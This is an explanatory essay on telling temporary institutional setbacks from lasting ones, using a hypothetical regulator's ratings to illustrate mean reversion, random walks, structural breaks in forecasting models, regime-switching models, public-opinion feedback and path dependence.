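# Mean reversion or regime change: forecasting whether institutional and geopolitical setbacks will last

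## Mean reversion, regime change and the choice of an average

Mean reversion is the tendency of a quantity that has strayed from its long-run level to move back towards it, because some force pulls it there. Regime change, in the statistical sense, is a lasting move of a system to a new long-run level or way of working. When a price drops, investors ask which of the two is happening, and students of politics ask the same about courts, elections, treaties and regulators. People who expect a recovery can wait for it, while those who expect the loss to last have to rebuild or adapt.

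Regime change here is a statistical term, unrelated to the overthrow of a government. A regulator that permanently loses half its staff under an unchanged constitution has gone through a regime change, while a statistics office that works exactly as it did before a coup has not.

### Four readings of one fall

Suppose a panel of experts rates a regulator's independence and competence out of 100 every year. Last year the rating was 80, which most people who deal with the regulator consider normal. This year it is 60. At least four things could explain the drop.

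Perhaps the regulator has not changed and the drop is measurement noise. The panel may have had two harsh new members, or met in the week of a scandal. Then the true level is still 80, and if the error does not recur, the best forecast is 80 for both next year and ten years out. But some errors persist. *Global Challenges to Democracy* recounts a dispute of this kind over V-Dem, a project that scores countries' democracy partly from expert judgements. Little and Meng (2024) objected that the experts' standards may shift over time. If a panel becomes stricter and stays stricter, the rating remains at 60 although the regulator is as good as ever.

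The regulator's fall may also be real but temporary. It had a bad director and a year of unfilled posts, but the statute, salaries and courts that produced its score of 80 are still in place and pull it back up. Forecasters often express the speed of recovery as a half-life, the time a mean-reverting series takes to close half the gap to its long-run level. With a half-life of two years, the regulator, now at 60, should score about 66 next year and 79 in ten years.

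A third possibility is that the rating follows a random walk, taking an independent random step each year from wherever it stands, so 80 was never a level to return to. The best forecast is then 60 both next year and in ten years, and only the uncertainty grows. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of course notes from Duke University, derives the rule that the typical error rises with the square root of the number of steps. If the usual yearly step is about 10 points, there is an even chance that next year's rating will lie between 53 and 67, and an even chance that the rating in ten years will lie between 39 and 81. A scale with a top and a bottom can only approximate a random walk, but the approximation is good enough here. The notes' real example is the dollar-euro exchange rate, whose day-to-day changes were almost completely random across 4,006 daily observations from 1999 to 2014. The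 notes also point out that simulated random walks regularly produce convincing trends, so a run of bad years is weak evidence that anything is pushing the regulator down. A long record close to 80, however, would count against a random walk.

Finally, the regulator may have moved to a new long-run level because parliament rewrote the statute, the best staff left, and firms learnt that they could ignore its letters. If that level is 60, the central forecast is again 60 for both next year and ten years from now, but the band around it is fairly narrow even in ten years. If next year's rating is 68, we would expect the gain to fade, whereas under a random walk we would forecast 68 from then on. The regulator could instead be halfway down to a new level of 40, in which case, with the same two-year half-life, it should score 54 next year and 41 in ten years.

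| Reading of the fall | Forecast for next year | Forecast for ten years out |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | 80 | 80 |
| Temporary shock, half-life of two years | 66 | 79 |
| Random walk, usual step of 10 points | 60 (even odds of 53 to 67) | 60 (even odds of 39 to 81) |
| New long-run level of 60 | 60 | 60, within a narrow band |

One more year of ratings will not do much to show which explanation is right. A rating of 63 would be hard to explain as pure noise but would fit every other explanation in the table. The forecasts separate clearly only at ten years, so forecasters who need an answer sooner have to look beyond the score and check whether the statute, the budget and the staff are still in place. Real declines also usually combine chance error in the rating with some damage that will heal and some that will not.

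### Regression to the mean needs no force

People often confuse mean reversion with regression to the mean, the statistical fact that a less extreme measurement usually follows an extreme one. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, explain it with exam marks. Students with extremely high midterm marks will, on average, get less extreme marks in the final, because an extreme mark usually reflects some luck that is unlikely to recur, not because the students have become less able. Francis Galton worked this out in the 1880s from family heights. On average, tall parents were taller than their children, and tall adult children were taller than their parents. No change in diet from one generation to the next could explain both.

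For institutions, the first problem is selection. A journalist who picks the worst-rated of two hundred regulators will probably pick one whose rating is partly due to bad luck. Suppose the group averages 80, and half of the variation in any year's ratings reflects lasting differences while the other half is temporary error. Regulators that scored 60 this year will then average about 70 next year, even without any reform. If a minister sacked their directors in between, the sackings would appear to have caused the improvement.

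The two effects also produce different patterns. Under regression to the mean alone, the group that scored 60 jumps to an average of 70 and stays there, because 70 was already its true average. With mean reversion and a two-year half-life, the ratings climb gradually, to 66, 70, 73 and then 75. A forecaster can also check whether the force behind mean reversion still works.

Shiffrin and colleagues say regression to the mean occurs wherever two paired measurements correlate imperfectly. Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, disagree. They say it is a property of some distributions, including the bell curve, but not of others, and that a few even show regression away from the mean. They also object to applying it to an individual case, because the direction of the expected change depends on the comparison group. In one of their examples, the same male student is expected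 to gain weight or lose it, depending on whether he is compared with the average for all students or for men. Similarly, if the regulator is rated 60, the forecast for next year is 70 when the group is regulators in rich democracies, with an average of 80, but 55 when it is all the world's regulators, with an average of, say, 50. The calculation can still be useful, but the forecaster has to choose the group and defend the choice.

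### Which average counts as normal

A forecast that "things will return to normal" is incomplete until it specifies which average is normal. Ben Garfinkel's blog essay *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) shows how the choice of average can change the forecast. Over the past two centuries democracy has spread across the world, with a serious reversal in the middle, and on that record a decline looks like a dip in a rising trend. But states have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time dictatorship was the norm. A few small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of hundred years and then lost it. Against this longer record, democracy is the deviation, and mean reversion would be a return to dictatorship.

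Garfinkel adds that two centuries is not long for a social trend. Witch-hunting in Europe took off in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth, while Christianity, Islam and the state have lasted far longer. A trend's age is therefore also weak evidence of whether it will last.

Five thousand years is also an arbitrary period to average over. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that before about twelve thousand years ago humans lived in bands without rulers and made decisions together. If he is right, autocracy is the deviation over the whole human past, though other researchers think early societies were more varied and often more unequal. Democracy also looks normal if we count only industrial states.

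Because the averages conflict, a forecast has to consider causes. Garfinkel borrows an explanation of democracy's rise from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their account, landed elites resisted democracy because voters could take and divide their land. Industrial elites had less to fear from democracy, because factories are harder to divide and their owners gain from an educated workforce, and more to fear from blocking it, because crowded cities make revolt a more credible threat. If machines eventually do nearly all the work, strikes lose their force and elites regain their old reasons to resist democracy. The computer scientist David Duvenaud has since made a related argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, attributing democracy's rise to competition between nations rather than moral enlightenment.

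The usual reply is that democratic institutions are sticky. Democracy is hard to establish, but once parties, armies, courts and voters' habits have adjusted to it, it is also hard to undo. On this view, the record of established democracies is a better guide to whether democracy will last than five thousand years of states that never had it. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) examines that record from 1920 to 2019 and finds that backsliding was followed by survival more often than by breakdown, and that economic development and party competition did much to protect democracies. Garfinkel accepts that stickiness could matter but doubts that it would preserve democracy for centuries after the conditions that produced it had gone. The paper's findings are largely compatible with his doubt, because the world was industrialising throughout that century and the evidence cannot show what happens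 when those conditions end.

The time horizon matters as much as the average. Garfinkel first gave an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live under proper democracy in a thousand years than today, assuming that people still exist and largely govern themselves. Garfinkel later cut this to 65%, describing the number as mostly made up, but put about 70% on the average country being more democratic in 2050 than when the essay appeared. These forecasts are compatible because the two-century trend toward democracy could continue for three more decades without lasting a millennium.

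### Base rates, benchmarks and the Brier score

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable. Jacob Steinhardt's lecture notes *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) estimate how likely Joe Biden was, in November 2021, to be president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, so it is also legitimate to exclude the five presidents who had left office by that point in their terms, which gives 49 of 53, or 92%. The notes also include a bad example, an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance in 2016 after placing him in a class of media-friendly candidates who "could never be president". Steinhardt recommends using the simplest class available or averaging over several. For an event that has had *n* chances and never happened, a rough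 rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) the next time. If none of eight comparable regulators had ever recovered, the forecast chance of the ninth recovering would be 10%.

The no-change forecast is that a value will stay the same, so a score of 60 today is forecast to be 60 next year and the year after. It requires no knowledge beyond the current value, which makes it a useful benchmark. A forecaster who cannot beat it, even with an elaborate theory of regulators, has not shown any skill.

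Forecasters commonly score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of recovery scores 0.09 if the regulator recovers and 0.49 if it does not. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score for weather forecasts and added the squared gaps for both rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2, double the modern ones.

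The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, as Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Without the squaring, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30 respectively, and forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

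### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose that ten regulators fall from 80 to 60 and that five of them are back near 80 ten years later. One forecaster gave every regulator a 90% chance of recovery, and another gave every regulator 10%. Each was nearly right five times and badly wrong five times, so both have a Brier score of 0.41, where lower is better. A third forecaster, who knew nothing about any particular regulator and said 50% every time, scores 0.25. A fourth, who could tell them apart and gave 80% to those that recovered and 20% to those that did not, scores 0.04.

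Forecasters who wrongly expect a recovery lose years waiting while the damage becomes harder to undo, and those who mistake a temporary setback for a lasting break can lead people to abandon an institution that was about to recover. Critics have accused scholars of democracy of both errors. In *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, Levitsky and Way complain that their field swung from extreme optimism in the 1990s to extreme pessimism. Kaufman (2025), on the other side, surveys "recovering backsliders" whose troubles were not over, including the United States, where Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 brought a second round of attacks on democratic institutions after the Biden years.

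The American case also shows that a count of recoveries depends on when it is made. A count made in 2023 might well have listed the United States as a return to normal, while one made in 2025 would probably have listed it as a return that failed. Selection matters too, because counting only failed recoveries overstates how often declines last, and counting only false alarms understates it. A fair count has to start from all declines, including those that reversed with little notice, and define in advance what counts as a recovery.

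## What forecasting models do when the long-run level moves

The earlier forecasts of 66 and 79, for a regulator that had suffered only a temporary shock, come from the simplest model of mean reversion. Let *y*(*t*) be the rating in year *t*, *m* the long-run level, and *r* a number between 0 and 1. Then:

*y*(*t*) = *m* + *r* × (*y*(*t* − 1) − *m*) + noise

Each year the rating keeps a fraction *r* of its distance from *m*, and chance adds or takes away a little. After *h* years a fraction *r*ʰ of the distance remains. The noise averages out to zero, so the forecast for *h* years ahead, starting from today's rating *y*, is:

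*m* + *r*ʰ × (*y* − *m*)

The half-life in years is then ln 0.5 / ln *r*. An *r* of 0.71 gives the two-year half-life of the earlier example, 0.8 gives about three years, and 0.95 gives more than thirteen. When *r* is 1, the rating no longer tends to return to its long-run level, and the model becomes a random walk.

### An error that repeats every year

If a rating has dropped to 60, a model with a long-run level of 80 and an *r* of 0.8 forecasts 64 for next year, 67 for the year after and about 73 in five years. But if parliament has rewritten the regulator's statute and the long-run level is now 60, the rating stays around 60, and the forecast is 4 points too high for next year and about 13 points too high for five years ahead.

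In general, if the long-run level has dropped by *D* and the series now sits at the new level, the forecast is *m* − *r*ʰ*D* while the outcome averages *m* − *D*, so the forecast is too high by *D*(1 − *r*ʰ) on average. A year later the forecaster puts 60 into the same formula, gets 64 and is again 4 points too high. The error recurs until somebody re-estimates the model. British productivity forecasts after 2008 followed a similar pattern.

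The error is hard to notice. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, a single 4-point miss is unremarkable, and it takes six or seven years of such misses before their average is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The formula does even worse while the decline is still under way, because it forecasts a rise when the rating is falling. Suppose the long-run level falls to 60 when the rating is 80. On average the rating then goes to 76, 72.8 and 70.2. At 76, the old formula forecasts a rise to 76.8, but the rating falls to 72.8. At 72.8, it forecasts a rise to 74.2, but the rating falls to 70.2. Each forecast is again 4 points too high.

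Re-estimating on all the data helps only slowly. Twenty years near 80 followed by five years near 60 average 76, still 16 points above the new level. The re-estimated *r* also drifts towards 1, because a rating that stays 16 points below its estimated long-run level seems to have almost nothing pulling it back. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, show this in a model of British money holdings. Before a legal change in 1984, the estimated pull closed about 10% of the gap each quarter. With the later years in the sample, it closed only 5%. The re-estimated model tracked the data better, but largely because it relied less on its long-run level.

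### When the fall was only a passing shock

If the statute is intact and the regulator simply had a bad year, the model with the old level is right. The forecaster who predicts 60 for every future year is then wrong by the same amounts, 4 points too low for next year and 13 too low for five years ahead.

The two mistakes are the same size for anyone who has to commit today, but for people who forecast again every year, false pessimism shrinks on its own while false optimism lasts until they change the model. The no-change forecaster starts from 64 the next year and from 67 the year after, so the average miss falls from 4 points to 3.2 and then 2.6 as the rating recovers. The forecaster who holds on to an outdated level of 80 misses by 4 points every year.

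Usually nobody knows which case applies. Let *w* be the probability that the long-run level is still 80, *a* the forecast if it is, and *b* the forecast if it has moved to 60. Leaving aside the noise, which no forecast can remove, a single forecast *f* has an expected squared error of *w*(*a* − *f*)² + (1 − *w*)(*b* − *f*)². This is smallest when *f* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*, so the best forecast is a probability-weighted mix of the two. For the regulator it is:

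60 + *w* × 20 × (1 − 0.8ʰ)

At even odds, this gives forecasts of 62 for next year and 67 for five years ahead. If recovery has a 70% chance, the forecasts are 63 and 69. At even odds, uncertainty about the level adds 45 to the expected squared error of the five-year forecast if the forecaster mixes the two explanations, and 90 if they rely on only one.

The mixed forecast of 67 minimizes expected squared error, although neither explanation predicts that rating. Someone deciding whether to rebuild the regulator should look at *w* itself and revise it as each new rating comes in.

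### Why a moved average does the most damage

Econometricians call a change in a series' long-run average a location shift. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, describe unanticipated location shifts as the "key culprit" when forecasts turn out much worse than a model's past record suggests. They trace these shifts to institutional, political, legal, financial and technological change, and say that people understand them better afterwards than at the time.

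Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show algebraically, in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, why other flaws in a model do little harm compared with a shift in the long-run average. A model that leaves out half the relevant variables will fit worse, but as long as the omitted variables keep varying around the same averages, its forecasts will still be right on average and no less accurate than its past fit would suggest. If every coefficient in the true process changes but the long-run average stays the same, the forecast errors get larger but are not biased in either direction. If the average moves, even a model that exactly matched the process that generated the past will keep missing in the same direction, year after year.

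Forecasters can therefore check the direction of their misses. When a regulator's ratings become more erratic, forecasts miss by more, sometimes high and sometimes low. A run of misses on the same side suggests that the long-run level has moved. The check will be slow if the shift is small compared with the noise. Most shifts are also gradual, and Castle and colleagues expect the data to show a smooth slide rather than a single step.

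Models with a fixed long-run level are very common in economics. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, counts almost all regressions among them, along with the large models that central banks use. They correct towards the equilibrium that held in the data used to estimate them, which helps in stable times but tends to make their forecasts move in the opposite direction to the data after that equilibrium shifts.

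### Cruder models and what they cost

Hendry's main example is the British money stock. A model estimated on data from 1963 onwards explained how much money people held using prices, spending and the interest rate they gave up by keeping cash or a current account. The Banking Act of 1984 then allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. People gave up much less interest by holding money, so they held far more of it. Over the next five years, the model forecast a large fall in money holdings, but they had their largest sustained rise on record.

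Hendry compared several alternatives over the same twenty quarters. The simplest uses last quarter's growth as the forecast for this quarter. A more refined method, differencing, keeps the model's estimate of how quickly gaps close but removes the fixed level. For the regulator, it forecasts that next year's change will be *r* times this year's change. If the rating has just dropped from 80 to 76, the forecast change is 0.8 × −4, or −3.2, which gives 72.8, exactly where the rating goes on average. The calculation doesn't use the old long-run level, so an outdated level can't bias the forecast.

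| Method for forecasting quarterly growth in real money, 1984 to 1989 | Average error (percentage points) | Root mean squared error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with its old equilibrium | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Original model after differencing | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Repeat last quarter's growth | under 0.001 | 2.25 |
| Repeat average growth of the last four quarters | −0.07 | 1.8 |
| Model that includes interest on current accounts | 0.06 | 1.14 |
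| The same model after differencing | 0.05 | 1.79 |

The cruder methods removed nearly all of the bias. But the last two rows show that where the model was already right, differencing raised the typical error from 1.14 to 1.79 points, because any chance fluctuation in the latest figure passes directly into the next forecast. The comparison slightly favors the correct model, since its "forecasts" used same-quarter values of some variables that a real forecaster would not have had.

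The same law was a break for one model and an ordinary event for the other, which already included interest on current accounts. Clements and Hendry make the general point that whether a structural break occurs depends on the model as much as on the world. A forecaster whose model of the regulator includes the statute and the budget will see a cause for a fall that looks unexplained to someone who follows only the rating.

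Robust methods do not always forecast better. Differencing doubles the variance of the forecast error, so for one-year forecasts it beats the old model only when the yearly bias, *D*(1 − *r*), is larger than the noise. In the money example, the bias was about 5% a quarter and the noise 1.5%, so differencing was much more accurate. For the regulator, the bias is 4 points and the noise 5, so even after the shift the old model's typical one-year error is 6.4 points, compared with 7.1 for the differenced model.

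The no-change forecast offers a better trade-off here. Once the rating has settled at its new level, this forecast typically misses by 5.3 points one year ahead. For a regulator whose level had never shifted, its typical miss over ordinary years would also be 5.3 points, against 5.0 for the true model. The choice of forecast matters more at longer horizons. Five years ahead, the no-change forecast typically misses by 9.7 points in either case, while the model with the level of 80 typically misses by 7.9 if that level still holds and 15.6 if it does not.

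Castle and colleagues (2016) forecast British output growth over fourteen quarters from the start of 2008, during and after the recession. Standard models made large errors, while versions that were differenced, or that added the latest error back into the next forecast, avoided a systematic failure. Output fell by about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and a model built on a long-run relationship in data going back to 1865 forecast unemployment well. Differencing did not help with the unemployment forecasts, and in 2010 it made them worse.

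### Breaks that have not happened yet

All these devices adapt after a shift, but none can predict one. Hendry shows that if the long-run level moves after the forecaster has published, the model with a fixed equilibrium and the device that repeats recent growth have the same bias. The cruder methods have an advantage only from the next forecast onward. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry wrote in 2008 that predicting the timing, form and size of a location shift "seems beyond the scope of present methods".

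The 2016 review by Castle and colleagues lists what forecasting a break requires. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available in time, and the forecaster needs a model that already uses that information and gives accurate enough results. This is sometimes less hopeless for institutions than for money demand, because a draft law that abolishes a regulator's independence is public months before the rating falls. But a forecaster learns of the change from the draft law, since past ratings contain no trace of it.

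Even a recent break is hard to recognise from its first data point. A rating of 60 after years at 80 could be a location shift or a measurement error, and the two call for opposite forecasts. Castle and colleagues suggest that forecasters can tell them apart after a few periods, using later revisions and more frequent data. They are less enthusiastic about modelling a break while it unfolds, because that requires a theory of the shape it will take and improves little on the simple robust devices.

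### Why a short record rarely settles the question

Forecasters can test whether a series reverts to its mean, but the usual tests assume that *r* is 1, a random walk, and reject this only if the data contradict it strongly enough. The data seldom do when the record is short and *r* is near 1, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that the series is a random walk.

Few institutions have 25 years of consistent ratings, and even that many would give only an imprecise estimate of *r*. If the true *r* is 0.8, the standard error is roughly 0.12, so the plausible range runs from 0.56 to just over 1. That range covers everything from a half-life of little more than a year to no pull toward the long-run level.

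More data would narrow the range but never quite settle the question. Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, points out that any series with a random-walk component is the sum of a pure random walk and a part that reverts, and that the random walk can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the regulator's rating returns quickly to its long-run level, but that level wanders by a tenth of a point a year. Over 25 years the level will typically have moved by half a point. Strictly, this rating does not revert to a fixed mean, but no test on a record of that length could show it, and a fixed-mean model would do just as well for any forecast that matters. Cochrane concludes that it is more useful to ask which model better approximates the sample at hand. Political scientists have the same problem. Webb, Linn and Lebo (2020), in *Beyond the Unit Root Question*, call the tests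 "notoriously unreliable" and propose a method for studying long-run relationships without first classifying the series.

A single break in a series can hide its mean reversion. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that if a series is stable around a trend that has broken once, the standard tests cannot reject the random walk, even with unlimited data. Suppose a rating hovers around 80 for twenty years and around 60 for the next twenty. Its overall average is 70, but it spends two decades above that level and two decades below it. Anyone who fits one fixed level will therefore find hardly any pull towards it, even though the rating was strongly pulled towards 80 and later towards 60.

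Perron then allowed for one break in each of fourteen American economic series that earlier researchers had examined. With a drop in level at the crash of 1929, he could reject the random walk for eleven of them. He could also reject it for quarterly postwar output, with a slowdown in growth from the oil shock of 1973. On this reading, most shocks to the economy faded and only those two had lasting effects.

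Perron's result depends on treating the two events as exceptional, and he fixed their dates in advance. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, estimated the break date from the data and found less evidence against the random walk. The same problem arises with institutional ratings. If forecasters see a rating fall and then test for a break in that year, they are more likely to find one, so they should require stronger evidence for it.

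### Regimes that come and go

The models so far assume that the level moves once and permanently. In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) proposed a model in which a series switches back and forth between a few regimes, each with its own average. The forecaster can't observe the regime directly but infers the probability of each one from the data, and the model gives the probability of moving from one to another. Hamilton applied the model to postwar American output and found recurring switches between growth and contraction. A typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output. Growth returned to its normal rate, but output did not make up the loss, so whether the economy recovered depends on whether one means the growth rate or the level.

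If *p* is the chance of staying in a regime from one period to the next, the chance that the regime lasts exactly *k* periods is *p*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*), and its expected duration is 1/(1 − *p*) periods. Hamilton's *What's Real About the Business Cycle?* (2005) estimated *p* for monthly American unemployment from 1948 to 2004 as 0.971 in normal times, 0.778 in a mild recession and 0.492 in a severe one, which gives expected durations of about 34 months, four and a half months and two months.

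Suppose the regulator has two regimes, a good one around 80 and a bad one around 60, with a 98% chance each year of staying in the good one and a 90% chance of staying in the bad one. The bad regime lasts ten years on average, though half of all bad spells end within seven. Starting from 60, the average forecast is 62 next year, 68 in five years and 72 in ten. This average rises gradually, as in slow mean reversion, but each individual regulator stays near 60 until it jumps back to 80.

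The expected duration is sensitive to errors in *p*. Hamilton's estimate of 0.971 has a standard error of 0.010, and moving it by that much in either direction changes the expected duration from 34 months to 26 or 53. That estimate uses more than fifty years of monthly data covering several recessions. A forecaster studying a single decline at one regulator has no completed spell from which to estimate *p*, and must estimate it from comparable cases. The formula also assumes that a regime is as likely to end in its twentieth year as in its first. If a damaged institution becomes harder to repair the longer the damage lasts, *p* rises with time, and 1/(1 − *p*) calculated from the early years will be too short.

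## What pulls institutions back and what holds them in a new state

In the forecasting models, the parameter *r* sets how fast a rating returns to its long-run level. In politics, that speed depends on voters objecting, an opposition winning office and judges striking down orders. If they stop, *r* rises towards 1 and the return slows, but a forecaster can't predict this from the earlier ratings. Meanwhile, other people, such as officials who owe their jobs to the new state and owners of firms that have adapted to it, gain reasons to keep it.

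### Public opinion as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the American public responds to government spending much as a thermostat responds to room temperature. The public's demand for more of a policy is the gap between the level it wants and the level it has, so fewer people ask for more when the government does more, and demand rises again when the government cuts.

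Wlezien tested this with surveys that asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and on five kinds of social programme. Wlezien measured net demand as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much", and related its yearly changes to changes in the budgets Congress approved from 1977 to 1991, allowing for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. Each 1% increase in the defence budget, after inflation, lowered net demand for defence spending by 2.7 points. Net demand rose by 11.5 points a year when nothing else changed, so the defence budget had to grow by about 4.3% a year to keep it steady.

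For social programmes taken together, the effect of an extra 1% was 0.18 points, fifteen times weaker than for defence. For single programmes, Wlezien found no reliable response except on welfare. The likely reason is that people know less about these budgets, since newspapers report the defence budget prominently but hardly cover the budget for, say, big cities.

Fifteen yearly observations from one country are limited evidence, though the defence result barely changed when Wlezien left out the big increases of 1981 and 1982. Hartley and Russett had found no such response in 1992. Wlezien thinks this is partly because they averaged each year's polls, which hid a reaction that came just after the budget decision. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka report in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good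 signal of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it, not only its best-informed members.

Public opinion pulls policy back only if politicians act on it. Wlezien (1996), in *Dynamics of Representation*, treats their response as the second half of a feedback loop in which the public also responds to policy. The speed of reversion depends on the product of the two responses. Suppose that each year the public notices half of the gap between the policy it wants and the policy it has, and that the government meets 40% of the resulting demand. Policy then closes 20% of the gap a year, giving an *r* of 0.8 and a half-life of about three years. If the public notices only a tenth of the gap, *r* is 0.96 and the half-life is seventeen years. If the government ignores opinion altogether, *r* is 1 and the policy stays where it is.

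This loop is probably weak for the regulator that fell from 80 to 60. Most people have never heard of its rating, and Americans hardly reacted to spending on any single social programme. A disaster that the regulator should have prevented might draw the public's attention, but its timing is a matter of luck. Opinion also pulls policy towards the level the public wants, which may differ from the level experts rate highly. If voters thought the old regulator was too strict, they will welcome the fall.

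The demand for more can also fade because people get used to less. If the public wanted a regulator with a strength of 80 and now has one at 60, many people will tell pollsters they want a stronger regulator. If they come to accept 60, the polls will look the same as they would after a full recovery. This seems more likely on some issues than on others. Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, accept the thermostat model for issues that divide the parties, but say that issues of cultural change, where a society's values are shifting, produce long trends in one direction.

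### Elections, courts and other outside bodies

Alternation in power is a blunter restoring force. A government damages an institution and loses an election, and its successor repairs the damage. If the government has a 60% chance of winning each election and elections come every four years, it will stay in office for ten years on average and has a 22% chance of winning the next three elections. Suppose it now redraws the districts and takes over the main broadcasters, which raises its chance of winning each election to 80%. Its average time in office doubles to twenty years, and its chance of winning the next three rises to 51%, even though the opposition can still win.

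The new government must also be willing and able to restore the institution, and parties often stop objecting to a power once they hold it. If there is a 60% chance of a change of government within ten years, a 50% chance that the new government is willing, and a 50% chance that a willing government is able, the chance of repair is 15%. Changes of government also undo improvements as readily as damage, so where the parties disagree about the regulator, its rating may keep rising and falling with elections.

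Courts can act without waiting for an election, as long as the judges do not owe their seats to the government they are judging. On a court of nine with staggered nine-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year. A government that lasts one four-year term appoints four judges and never has a majority. If it wins again, it gains a majority in its fifth year. It can speed this up by adding six seats, which gives it eight judges out of fifteen in its second year. Even independent judges decide only the cases that somebody brings, and they depend on officials to carry out their rulings. A court that reinstates the regulator's director after two years restores the director's legal powers, but the inspectors who left in the meantime may have found other jobs.

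Auditors, central banks, provincial governments and the press can check a government in similar ways, as long as it neither pays nor appoints them. Counting these safeguards usually overstates the protection they give, because they are seldom independent of one another. Voters need the press to learn what happened, and a government with a large enough majority may be able to replace the judges, the auditor and the head of the public broadcaster in one session. Four independent safeguards, each with an even chance of working, would give a 94% chance that at least one does. If all four depend on the same election, that chance may be close to 50%.

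### Why a change can stick

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that increasing returns are common in politics, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step on it more attractive than the alternatives. Social scientists call the result path dependence, because where a society ends up depends on the order of early events, including small ones. Pierson took the sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. A new arrangement costs a lot to set up but little to continue, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful as others use it, and people adopt it because they expect it to prevail. For example, when a regulator is weakened, firms design products for the looser rules, lawyers specialise in those rules, and investors price companies as if the rules will stay.

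Pierson illustrated the idea with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can do so anywhere between none and all. The first draw moves the share from a half to two-thirds or one-third, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. If the first ball drawn is red, there is a 75% chance that red will be in the majority in the long run.

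For a forecaster, this means that damage of the same size is easier to reverse in its first year than in its tenth. The old arrangement also has increasing returns, built up over decades, and a new arrangement needs time to match them. The weakness of the theory is that scholars usually identify the decisive early moment only after they know what followed. Hogan and Doyle (2007) complain in *The Importance of Ideas* that earlier frameworks could identify such "critical junctures" only in hindsight, and they propose a way to add a predictive element. While events are still unfolding, nobody can be sure that the current year is one of the early, decisive ones.

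Rules have a more visible effect when they require a larger majority to undo a change than to make it. American presidents can declare a national emergency alone. Congress can vote to end it, but if the president vetoes the resolution, two-thirds of both houses must vote to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of two-thirds. The emergency ended only through alternation in power, when Joe Biden took office in 2021, and Trump declared a new one when he returned in 2025.

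A large temporary majority can create the same asymmetry on purpose. A government with 67 of 100 seats can write its changes into laws that only two-thirds of parliament can amend, and a successor with 60 seats cannot undo them. Such rules protect whatever is in place when they take effect, so they make institutional damage harder to do only if they predate it.

The damage from losing staff can last even if no rule entrenches it. Suppose the regulator has 100 inspectors and 60 of them, all with more than ten years' experience, resign. A new government can hire 60 replacements within a year. But they will need at least ten years to match that experience, and if a tenth of them leave each year, only about 21 will remain after ten years. The rating might recover quickly if the panel counts filled posts, but slowly if it judges competence. After an autocratic episode, the new government may also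 inherit loyalists of the old one whom it cannot easily dismiss.

Institutions also depend on what people expect of them, which is harder to measure than staffing. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) treats institutions as stabilised sets of expectations, which would explain why they can be reliable for years and then give way suddenly. A regulator's letter works because the firm that receives it expects a fine for ignoring it, and expects its competitors to take such letters seriously too. Ferguson (2016), in *The Political Economy of Collective Action and Radical Reform*, similarly describes radical reform as the displacement of a social equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Once firms expect letters to go unenforced, each has a reason to ignore them, and restoring compliance takes the regulator more effort than maintaining it did.

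### Two stable states

Suppose the regulator oversees 100 identical firms. Each firm obeys this year if the pressure on it is at least 120 points. Each inspector adds one point, and so does each firm that obeyed last year, because cheating stands out more when competitors are honest.

With 50 inspectors and every firm obeying, the pressure on firms is 150 points and they keep obeying. If the government cuts the inspectors to 30, the pressure falls to 130 and the firms still obey. If it cuts them to 10, the pressure falls to 110 and all the firms stop obeying. If the government then rehires the 40 inspectors, the pressure is only 50 points, because no firm obeyed last year, and the firms go on cheating.

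With 50 inspectors, then, the system has two stable states, one in which all firms obey and one in which none do. Which state it is in depends on its past, a property called hysteresis. To get out of the bad state, the government needs 120 inspectors, more than twice the old number, but only for one year, because 50 are enough to keep firms obeying once they have started again. A real industry has both cautious and reckless firms, so obedience would decline more gradually, but regaining it can still take more enforcement than maintaining it.

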